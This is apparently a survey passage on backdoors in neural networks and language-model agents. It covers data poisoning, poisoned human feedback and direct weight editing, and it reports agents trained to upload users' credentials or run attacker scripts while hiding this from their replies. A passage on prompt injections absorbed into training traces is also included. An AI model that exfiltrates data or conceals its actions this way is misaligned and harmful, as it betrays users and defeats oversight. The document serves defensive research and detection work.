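The German backdoor did not last as well. Its success rate fell slowly as training continued on clean data, and fine-tuning Pythia to answer German questions in English brought it close to zero. Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 gibberish models through the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, so those runs show how little poison can plant a backdoor but not whether the backdoor would reach users. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a developer's collection and filtering.

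### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

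They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the size of the dataset, β the number of poisoned examples and s the attack success rate:

s = (2/n)^(b^β), with b about 0.9.

Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/b).

Dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β by about a sixth, whatever the value of b. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the double logarithm describes these runs and should not be extrapolated to much larger datasets.

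The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on how the victim trains. In the 1,000-example GPT-3.5 runs, cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. This fits the toy model, in which smaller steps raise the weight on the trigger more slowly. The order of the training data also matters. When the poisoned examples for Llama all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When they came last, 100 examples worked but 20 did not, and a learning rate that shrank towards the end of training made even the larger sets of poisoned examples ineffective. An attacker who supplies data usually controls none of this, but many developers shuffle their data, which favours the attacker.

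### 161 runs with a harder behaviour

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that can read files and run programs through a command line. The backdoored agent carries out the user's request correctly, but once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, it also uploads the user's credentials to an outside address. The attacker is whoever fine-tunes and publishes the model. In the main tests, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the agent's replies never mentioned the upload.

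The agent learned to hide the upload without being trained separately to do so. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of an ordinary one with a later date and the upload inserted as an extra action, so the reply that followed described only the legitimate work. The original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when it was shown the same upload in its context.

Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs to find out how many poisoned examples it takes to install the backdoor. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, however large a share of the data those examples made up.

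They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not. The runs show that too few poisoned examples fail even when they make up nearly half the data. They are weaker evidence that adding clean data does not weaken the attack, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues. The backdoor also took hold more often as the share of poison rose, from none of 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%, with one dip in between that is small enough to be chance.

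Having enough examples did not guarantee success either. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training loss was almost the same in all four, so a developer could not have used it to tell which model had the backdoor.

The gap between 750 examples here and 50 to 90 for the German backdoor probably has several causes, including the model and the training method. The trigger is also subtler, because this agent had to tell one year from others in otherwise identical conversations, while Souly and colleagues used three invented Latin-sounding words that stand out in any text. The number of examples needed for one attack is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another, even if it barely changes as the clean data grows.

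### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

In the same 161 runs, clean examples made the backdoor less likely to fire without its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. People would soon notice an agent that uploaded credentials without the trigger, so an attacker needs plenty of clean examples as well as enough poisoned ones.

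Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that their poisoned examples had no visible effect until they added clean ones. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

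A small sum shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's tendency to show some behaviour is a if the task is present, plus b if the trigger is present. Every poisoned example contains both, so training requires only that

a + b = 1,

and the model can attribute the behaviour to the task, to the trigger or to a mixture. Clean examples of the same task, with neither the trigger nor the behaviour, add the condition a = 0. That leaves b = 1, so the trigger now carries the whole effect. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model along these lines, in which a preference for small weights puts most of the behaviour on the task when there is no clean data to rule this out.

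The same calculation may explain why the agent showed its backdoor behaviour on ordinary days. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their models on the kind of task they had trained them on, so a behaviour attached to that task appeared throughout the tests. Clarke and colleagues tested their models on unrelated questions, and the models never showed the behaviour they had been trained on.

Clean data also strengthened backdoors in tasks other than number lists. Fine-tuning on 600 archaic bird names, with the name Michael in each request, made at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael sound as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding 9,000 clean images raised the success rate of a corner-patch trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the German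 backdoor, so the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data.

The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a second model, 100 archaic bird names produced the persona in only 7.7% of answers, compared with 77.3% for 600, with the same total amount of data. The results therefore show that clean data affects whether a backdoor forms, but not that poison must make up a fixed share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues may not have met the problem in their fine-tuning runs because their clean data gave the model a contrast with the poison. In the runs on harmful requests, the datasets included one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example. In the German runs, the clean data consisted of questions answered in English. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could miss a backdoor that would appear once the batch was combined with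 the rest of the dataset.

### Input length as a trigger

A fixed number of poisoned examples makes sense when the trigger never occurs in clean data. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested input length as a trigger, and inputs of the chosen length are common in ordinary data. Their poisoned examples were ordinary texts of a suitable length with the attacker's label, so they contained no odd phrase that could give them away. Ninety of them gave an average success rate of 91% on a task with four possible topics, where a clean model would choose the attacker's topic about 25% of the time.

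Length can serve as a trigger because a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, receives each token's position along with the token. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving a backdoored model texts well below the trigger length and multiplying the position numbers by three. This made the tokens appear further apart, and the model chose the attacker's topic every time, up from 24.2% of the time. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect, so the model was responding to the distances between tokens, which grow as a text gets longer.

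The attack worked on four models, and on versions of one of them with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In other tests, the attack aimed to make the model reveal the developer's private instructions, and the model revealed instructions that were not in its training data. A long conversation could also cross the threshold by accident, though Wen and colleagues regard that attack as a proof of concept.

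A trigger based on text length becomes less reliable when the model also learns the right answer from clean texts of the same length. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such texts, the success rate of a trigger set to one exact length fell to 78%. A trigger that covered every length above a threshold still succeeded 95% of the time.

This suggests when a share should matter again. Let m be the number of poisoned examples with the trigger, and k the number of clean examples that happen to contain it. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, training pushes the probability of the target behaviour on triggered inputs towards

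m / (m + k).

If the trigger occurs in a fraction q of D clean documents, then k = qD, and keeping the probability at some level r requires

m = qD · r / (1 − r).

The required number now grows in proportion to the clean data. With an invented phrase, q is practically zero, so this term disappears, which fits the results of Souly and colleagues. An attacker who wants victims to set off the trigger themselves needs one that is common in the victims' surroundings but rare in the training data.

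### From pretraining to a command-line agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing the name of the AI company Anthropic as a trigger. Such paths are presumably rare on the web but could be common on that company's machines. For comparison, they also tested a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. Either trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time without tampering with the model again.

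The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data and otherwise trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. To turn each model into an agent that converts requests into commands, they fine-tuned it on clean examples of command-line work and general conversation, trained it on human preferences for safe answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded commands that solved the task.

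In their main measure, the agent attempts each request 32 times, and the attack succeeds if any attempt contains the malicious command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The table shows this success rate beside the share of single attempts that succeeded, both measured after all the clean training and averaged over three seeds.

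| Model size | Ordinary path, any of 32 | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures give very different impressions. An agent that runs the attacker's script half the time is dangerous by any standard, but 1.8% is a much weaker result than 10.5%. The figures also show that success with the rare string was uneven. If every request had the same 1.8% chance at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

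1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The measured figure was 10.5%, so a small group of requests must account for most of the successes, and retrying the others would rarely help.

The controls support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and after the clean training the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The ordinary trigger also worked on paths absent from the poisoned documents, so the model had learned to respond to the company's name rather than to a list of paths. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

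### Stated rules and examples

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms. One imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The other used ordinary technical prose, such as a manual page or a note about a software change, to state the rule linking the trigger to the command as if it were a fact about how systems behave. In the largest model, stated rules gave the 92.7% and 10.5% in the table, while example conversations gave 3.2% with the ordinary path and almost nothing with the rare string.

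This is surprising because the example conversations look more like what the agent will later see. Hu and colleagues suggest that this resemblance made them fragile. The model learns a way of replying from the examples, then learns another way of replying to similar messages during clean fine-tuning. It learns a stated rule as something closer to a fact, and can still act on it afterwards because clean fine-tuning shows it how to use commands without contradicting that fact. The attacker also didn't know which markers the developer would use to separate the turns of a conversation, so the examples used other formats, while the prose needed no markers.

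The timing fits this account. With stated rules, attack success was usually low straight after pretraining, before the model had learned the agent's format, and rose once fine-tuning had taught it that format. But Hu and colleagues did not test the explanation separately. They also wrote the rules in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so part of the rules' advantage may come from their greater variety. Either way, a filter that looks for stray chat transcripts in web data would miss the stated rules, which were more effective.

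### Number and share in the agent experiment

In the table, larger models were more vulnerable, but the model sizes spanned only a sevenfold range and the results varied widely between seeds. For the middle-sized model with the ordinary path, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84%. The results cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters, because models of every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison.

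Hu and colleagues also tested lower doses on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and one seed. At a dose of 0.1%, the backdoor succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of requests. This rate was 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The backdoor rarely worked on a single attempt at these two lower doses, with success rates of 0.04% and 0.07%.

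A further set of runs scaled the corpus to the size of the model. In the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the malicious command never appeared after the clean training. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 0.6% of the time for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens, and 20.8% of the time for the middle one, trained on 40 billion. The same number of poisoned documents thus gave different results, but the model and the corpus grew together and each run had only one seed, so these runs cannot separate the effect of either from chance.

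The failure of 250 documents here is consistent with their success in the gibberish experiment. Running a particular command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and Hu and colleagues tested for it after extensive clean training, while Souly and colleagues tested their attack at the end of pretraining. The documents here were also much shorter. By the stated rates, they averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the 420,000 in the other experiment. Comparing attacks by their number of documents can mislead when the documents differ this much in length.

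### Three ways into an agent's training

Attackers can poison more than an agent's pretraining data, because many developers also fine-tune agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three points of entry for an attack. It used two standard tests. In one, an agent uses software tools to serve retail or airline customers, and in the other, it carries out tasks on websites. The attacks were meant to make the agent send private information about the user or the task to an outside server.

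In the simplest attack, the attacker supplies some of the training traces. In the retail test, with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. In the web test, with about 45,000 clean examples, the success rate first rose above zero at 225 poisoned ones and reached 99% at 454. The attack needed about three times as many poisoned examples to begin working in the web test, although they made up only a quarter as large a share of the data. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the tasks were too different for a strong conclusion.

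An attacker can instead publish a model that already has a backdoor and wait for a developer to fine-tune it. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on clean data, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in the customer-service test and at 100% in the web test. The backdoors had been planted using very high rates of poisoned examples, 50% and 25% respectively, so the result may not hold for a backdoor planted with a few documents.

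The third attacker hides instructions in a web page or in the output of a tool, without directly altering the dataset or the model. Developers often collect traces by letting a strong "teacher" agent work in a real environment, then train a smaller, cheaper agent on those traces. If the teacher follows the hidden instructions, the record of its mistake becomes a training example. When the smaller agent later encountered the same instructions, it leaked the information 100% of the time in the customer-service test, with 200 poisoned examples, and 92% of the time in the web test, with 1,242.

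Those hidden instructions are a prompt injection, which can also work on an unpoisoned model. Boisvert and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, the same text succeeded 17% of the time in the customer-service test and 41% in the web test, so the training added about 83 and 51 percentage points. It planted a strong habit of obeying one particular injection, which is somewhat different from a backdoor with a meaningless trigger.

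In the retail test, the agent trained on these traces completed 44% of its tasks, compared with 23% before fine-tuning, so a developer would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect the data. With the same share of poison supplied directly, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the web test with 5% poison, a trigger that read like ordinary text succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a seemingly random string of the same length.

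### Poisoned human feedback

Developers often use people's judgements of a chatbot's answers to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants the chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

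They simulated this by adding the word to some of the requests in a public set of human comparisons and swapping the preferred answers. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, the reward model preferred the safer answer only 44% of the time when the word was present, down from 75%. Its accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall. Several other words and strings worked about as well.

The chatbot was much harder to backdoor. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived both stages only when the annotator had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100. The chatbot writes its own answers during the final stage, and it must produce a harmful one before the corrupted reward model can reward it. The secret word must also appear in the requests used at that stage, and Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the annotators' requests there. Poisoning more comparisons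 helps the attack because it strengthens the reward model's wrong preference and puts the secret word in more of those requests.

The attack needed less poisoned data when training made more passes over the data or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Because Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, it is unclear from their experiment whether an attacker on a larger feedback project would need to poison the same share of comparisons (5%) or the same number (about 2,100).

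## Experiments that alter code, weights, compilers or hardware

The attacks in the last two sections all work through training data. Even perfectly clean data does not protect a developer from an attacker who reaches a later stage of the pipeline. Tampered training code can generate its own poisoned examples. An attacker can also write a backdoor into finished weights, or hide it in the software that runs them or the memory that stores them.

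### Training code that makes its own poison

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the training code that computes the loss for each batch of examples. Their attacker gets the change into a library that the victim uses, such as an open-source project with dozens of contributors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind" because the attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but never sees the actual data, the training run or the finished model.

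The tampered code copies clean examples from the batch, adds the trigger, changes the labels and computes a second loss on the copies. It then returns a weighted sum:

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor

This is close to the sum in the basic poisoning attack, except that the poisoned examples exist only in memory, for one training step at a time.

The hard part is choosing the coefficients. An attacker who ran the training could try several values, but a blind attacker has to leave the choice to the code. At each step, the code can compute the gradient of each loss, which is the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest. It then picks the non-negative coefficients, adding up to 1, that make ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖² as small as possible, where g₀ and g₁ are the two gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the solution is

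α₀ = ‖g₁‖² / (‖g₀‖² + ‖g₁‖²),

so the loss with the larger gradient gets the smaller coefficient, and neither task swamps the other. In a test with three losses, this rule gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task, compared with 94.5% for equal fixed coefficients.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the backdoored networks classified images containing a trigger as "hen" 99% of the time. The trigger was a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel or a toy placed in the scene. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

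The second task can also be quite different from the first. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a network that reads two-digit numbers so that it added or multiplied the digits instead, with about 95% accuracy. A network that counted faces in photographs identified four particular people 62% of the time when one pixel was dark. A classifier of film reviews labelled 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, up from 53%. That attack doesn't require anyone to add a trigger to the reviews.

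Inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack. Retraining with the same library would plant the backdoor again, including in any "clean" model the developer trained for comparison. The attack takes extra time and memory, but to notice this a developer would have to know how much the run should use, and the attacker can reduce the overhead by attacking only a tenth of the batches. Adding a third loss can also hide the backdoor from a particular detector. Doing this for Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a model for a small pattern that acts like a trigger, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

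Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the array that holds it), not its value. They proposed also checking the computational graph, a record of the operations that produce the loss. The attacker's second loss needs an extra pass through the model, which alters the graph, so a program can detect it by comparing the graph with a signed copy at every training step. This works only if an expert has vetted the signed copy and the attacker can tamper with nothing but the loss code.

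### Editing finished weights

An attacker with write access to a trained model can add a backdoor without retraining it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the weights of image classifiers directly, using a few samples of similar data instead of the training set. They could tamper with about 90% of the individual filters in a convolutional network, and each change lowered accuracy by less than 5%, so an attacker has many filters to choose from.

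The researchers chose neurons that contributed little to the model's normal answers, made them respond to the trigger and to very little else, and strengthened their connection to the target label. Across four image datasets and four architectures, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and accuracy fell by less than 3%.

A comparison with the original weights would expose such an edit, but the attacker in this experiment is a company hired to train the model, so the user has no original. Hong and colleagues also kept the new filter weights within the range of the existing ones to make them harder to spot. They expect no automatic defence to be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can design a backdoor that evades it. They suggest that training companies instead supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed computation.

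In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether five general-purpose language models could plant backdoors by editing a network's weights directly, which used to take an expert. Each model received the target's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor, but no example data and no way to run the target. All five planted a backdoor in a small classifier of handwritten digits, and one successful edit changed only six weights. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with a larger image classifier and with a half-billion-parameter language model that classified news stories. When the word "flag" followed a story, the edited language model classified the story as sports in all 1,710 test cases, while the unedited versions did so at most 1.6% of the time.

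### Lazarus

Those edits produce a wrong label. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study published in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues used a similar edit to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. They call the method Lazarus because it puts dormant neurons to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

In the last feed-forward layer of a language model, each active neuron adds a vector to the running total that determines the next token. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA, has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, and many of them hardly matter. Zeng and colleagues established this by switching groups of neurons off and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

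KL = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the change. It is zero if the predictions are identical. In two of the three models tested, the average stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons off.

Lazarus assigns each chosen neuron one token of the attacker's command. The neuron should become active only when the trigger and the command's earlier tokens are present. It then raises its own token's score above the rest. A command of P tokens therefore takes about P neurons. A few neurons are enough for a download command like the one Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data.

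Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on the side effects. If switching the chosen neurons off changes predictions by an average divergence of κ, then under certain conditions an edit exists that produces the command and shifts the probabilities on a given set of ordinary inputs by an average of at most

√(κ/2) + ε,

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. For κ = 0.001, that is about 2.2 percentage points. One condition is that a flat boundary separates the activations that should set off each neuron from all the others. The method used in the experiments doesn't enforce this, so the case that Lazarus leaves normal behaviour alone rests on measurements.

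#### Success rates and false activations

The main experiments used a harmless command and two kinds of trigger. One was a sentence in the user's request, "This task is for Livia." The other was an ordinary string that turned up while the agent was working, such as "django" or "yml". With the second kind of trigger, and an edit fitted on about 2,400 examples, changing seven neurons made Nemotron predict the complete command in 99.7% of triggered test cases. Changing six neurons made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B do so in 83.7%. With only 23 examples, the rates were 98.8% for Nemotron and 51.0% for Qwen.

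Google's Gemma-4-31B reached 98.7% with the sentence and 100% with the string, but on the validation data that Zeng and colleagues used to choose its settings. These figures may be too high, since Qwen's score fell from 98.2% on its own validation data to 83.7% in the test.

These rates come from recorded conversations, in which the researchers supplied the command's earlier tokens when checking each later one. An agent in use has to produce every token itself. When Zeng and colleagues tested Nemotron under that condition, the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time with the sentence and 98.7% with the string.

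None of the three models produced the command on recorded conversations without the trigger. When Nemotron generated its own text, the string-triggered edit made it produce the command without the trigger in three of 2,169 runs (0.14%). The sentence-triggered edit caused no such false activations in 2,104 runs, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.14% (95% confidence). An attacker whose backdoored agent runs many thousands of times should expect an occasional false activation, which might reveal the backdoor.

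The attack is also sensitive to format, because the program around an agent only accepts commands written in a certain way. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of 60 neurons in Qwen to 15 formats. The edited model produced the complete output correctly 75% of the time in one of those formats, 26% in another and 40% in a format absent from the fitting data. In the format with 26% success, most failures had the right command but a mistake in the formatting around it.

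TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which an edited Nemotron agent spent three turns repairing a server as asked. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

### Why comparing weights works and testing does not

Ordinary tests would be unlikely to expose Lazarus. Unedited Qwen completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, unedited Qwen scored 65.8% and the edited versions scored 65.4% and 65.8%.

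Unlike testing behaviour, comparing a suspect model's weights with the originals doesn't require the trigger. Subtracting the original weights W from the suspect weights W′ gives a non-zero value at every altered weight, even if the neuron never becomes active. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, one non-zero value is enough to reject it. Editing seven neurons would change 21 vectors, three per neuron, out of more than 36,000 in that layer of Nemotron, and nothing else in the model.

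Many of the models that people download are fine-tuned or compressed versions, which differ from the original for legitimate reasons. Wang and colleagues applied various treatments to their news classifier and counted how many weights each one changed from the starting model. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less computing power than full fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Weights changed | Attack success |
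|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning, all weights | over 99.99% | no backdoor planted |
| Clean fine-tuning, LoRA | 69.16% | no backdoor planted |
| Further fine-tuning on poisoned data, all weights | 99.84% | 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on poisoned data, LoRA | 96.66% | 100% |
| Direct edit of the original model | 0.07% | 100% |
| Direct edit after full clean fine-tuning | 0.02% | 100% |
| Direct edit after clean LoRA fine-tuning | 0.11% | 100% |

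The count clearly separates direct edits from training but not poisoned training from clean training, so it tests only for backdoors planted by direct edits.

The comparison also depends on having the right original. If an attacker fine-tuned a model, edited it and published only the result, most weights would differ from the base model anyway, so a user comparing the two would have to look at the size of the changes. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft advises that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show large changes in a few vectors. This is plausible for Lazarus, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it, because they counted changes without measuring their size.

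Some edits can be detected without the original model for comparison. Zeng and colleagues built a classifier that looks for unusual neurons in the last feed-forward layer, and it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. They also asked two language models to audit the files. GPT-6 Astra judged 73% of the edited models to be tampered with but reached no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones.

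If one upload in a thousand to a large model hub contained such an edit, more than 99% of the classifier's alarms would be false. The edited models were also all variants of three base models, made by one method. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The mathematics from Zeng and colleagues gives some support to this worry, because the minimum size they can guarantee for the largest edited neuron shrinks as the attacker uses more neurons. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

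### Architecture and settings

Many users copy a model's definition from a public repository, so an attacker can put the backdoor in the architecture, which Gu and colleagues had ruled out. Suppose that the model computes

F(x) = f_θ(x) + g(x),

where f_θ is an ordinary network with weights θ, and g is a fixed calculation with nothing to learn. If g is zero on every clean input and large when the trigger appears, training on clean data has no effect on it. A developer who discards the weights and trains again from scratch gets a new θ and the same g. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated backdoors of this general kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) and found that they survived complete retraining. To find one, somebody has to read the model's definition or compare it with a trusted copy.

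An attacker can also use a model's settings to hide a backdoor during tests. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, attacked image classifiers whose layers contain several sub-networks called experts. The software sends each piece of an image to one or a few experts, and each expert accepts at most

C = (N/E) · c

pieces, where N is the number of pieces in the batch, E the number of experts and c an adjustable setting. Any surplus skips that layer.

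The attacker trains a backdoor into an early layer and trains a later layer to cancel it, then publishes the model with settings that lower c for large batches. In small batches, the later layer cancels the backdoor and the attack succeeds less than 9% of the time. In large batches, enough pieces skip the later layer for the attack to succeed 76% to 87% of the time. Clean accuracy stays within 1.3 points of an unattacked model's.

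Security tests generally use small batches because they need less computing, so they would miss the active backdoor. A tester could use the batch size planned for deployment, but would still have to find the trigger. Reading the settings might be easier, although Zou and colleagues point out that lowering c for large batches is also a legitimate way to save computing time.

### Compilers

*ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), describes a backdoor that the attacker inserts while a compiler translates the finished model. The attacker must tamper with the compiler or control the compilation, but the data, training code, architecture and stored weights can all be clean. Comparing the stored weights with the originals would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

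A developer could compare the model's answers to the same inputs before and after compilation. The two versions would agree whenever the trigger was absent, so this test, like ordinary accuracy tests, would miss the backdoor. The developer would learn more by inspecting the compiled program, or by recompiling the model with a trusted tool and comparing the two programs.

### Memory and random numbers

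A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip bits in them, an effect called Rowhammer. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, used it to plant a backdoor in a model that was already loaded into memory. Their attacker runs a program with ordinary user rights on the same physical memory as the victim, as can happen when customers share a cloud server. The attacker also needs the model's weights and a few test images, but not the training data.

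Earlier simulations had assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. On the memory that Tol and colleagues examined most closely, only 0.036% of the cells would flip. Memory is divided into pages of S = 32,768 bits, and they estimated that about n = 34 bits per page were vulnerable. If the attacker needs to flip k particular bits within one page, the chance that at least one of N pages is suitable is

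1 − (1 − ∏ᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ (n − i)/(S − i))ᴺ.

With 32,768 pages to choose from, the attacker is practically certain to find a suitable one if one bit must flip, but the chance falls to about 3% for two bits and about 0.003% for three. The attacker can therefore count on only one flip per page.

Tol and colleagues searched for a trigger and a set of bit flips that would work together under this limit. They planted the backdoor in a small image classifier by flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits. Their paper gives the backdoor's success rate as 92% in one place and 94% in another. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was about 90%. The difficulty of the attack depends on the hardware, since the average number of vulnerable bits per page ranged from 2 to 109 across six newer chips.

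The file on disk never changes, and the backdoor disappears when the program unloads the model, so a defender would have to check the weights in memory while the model was running. Tol and colleagues tried several existing countermeasures against bit flips and found that they failed, slowed the model too much or made it less accurate.

*DiffusionHijack* shows how an attacker who gets a tampered package onto the victim's machine can replace an image generator's random starting noise z with a chosen z*. The attack doesn't change the weights, even in memory. The generator is a diffusion model, which gradually turns the noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt c. With some common settings, nothing else in the process is random, so the picture is a fixed function f(z, c).

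If the attacker has also predicted the prompt, the model produces an exact copy of the intended picture. This worked in all 100 trials on three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. With other prompts, the attacker has much less control. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the intended picture was only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for random noise.

*DiffusionHijack* calls its attack inherently undetectable, which is too strong. The pictures passed an automatic safety filter at least 98% of the time. But in the simplest version of the attack, the noise is the same on every call, so a user who entered the same prompt twice would get the same picture both times. Checking the installed packages against official releases could also reveal the change.

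The proposed defence, a hardware device that draws random numbers from quantum effects, reduced the similarity to the level expected by chance. However, the defended system also passed its noise directly to the image generator, bypassing the tampered function. An ordinary random-number generator from a trusted source would probably have worked as well if its output had also bypassed that function.

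### How these routes compare with data poisoning

| Route | Access needed | Precision | Where traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishing or labelling examples | Outsiders usually can't test the trigger before release | Data and weights |
| Training code | A change to a library the victim uses | Poison in as many batches as the attacker wants, but no view of the result | Code and weights |
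| Stored weights | Write access to the model | Attacker can test and correct the edit | Weights |
| Architecture | Control of the model's definition | Trigger rule is fixed in advance | Model code |
| Compiler | Control of the compiler or the compilation | Trigger rule is fixed in advance | Compiled program |
| Memory | A program on the same physical memory, and knowledge of the weights | Limited by which bits will flip | Running memory only |
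| Random numbers | A tampered package on the victim's machine | Exact only for a predicted prompt | Installed software |

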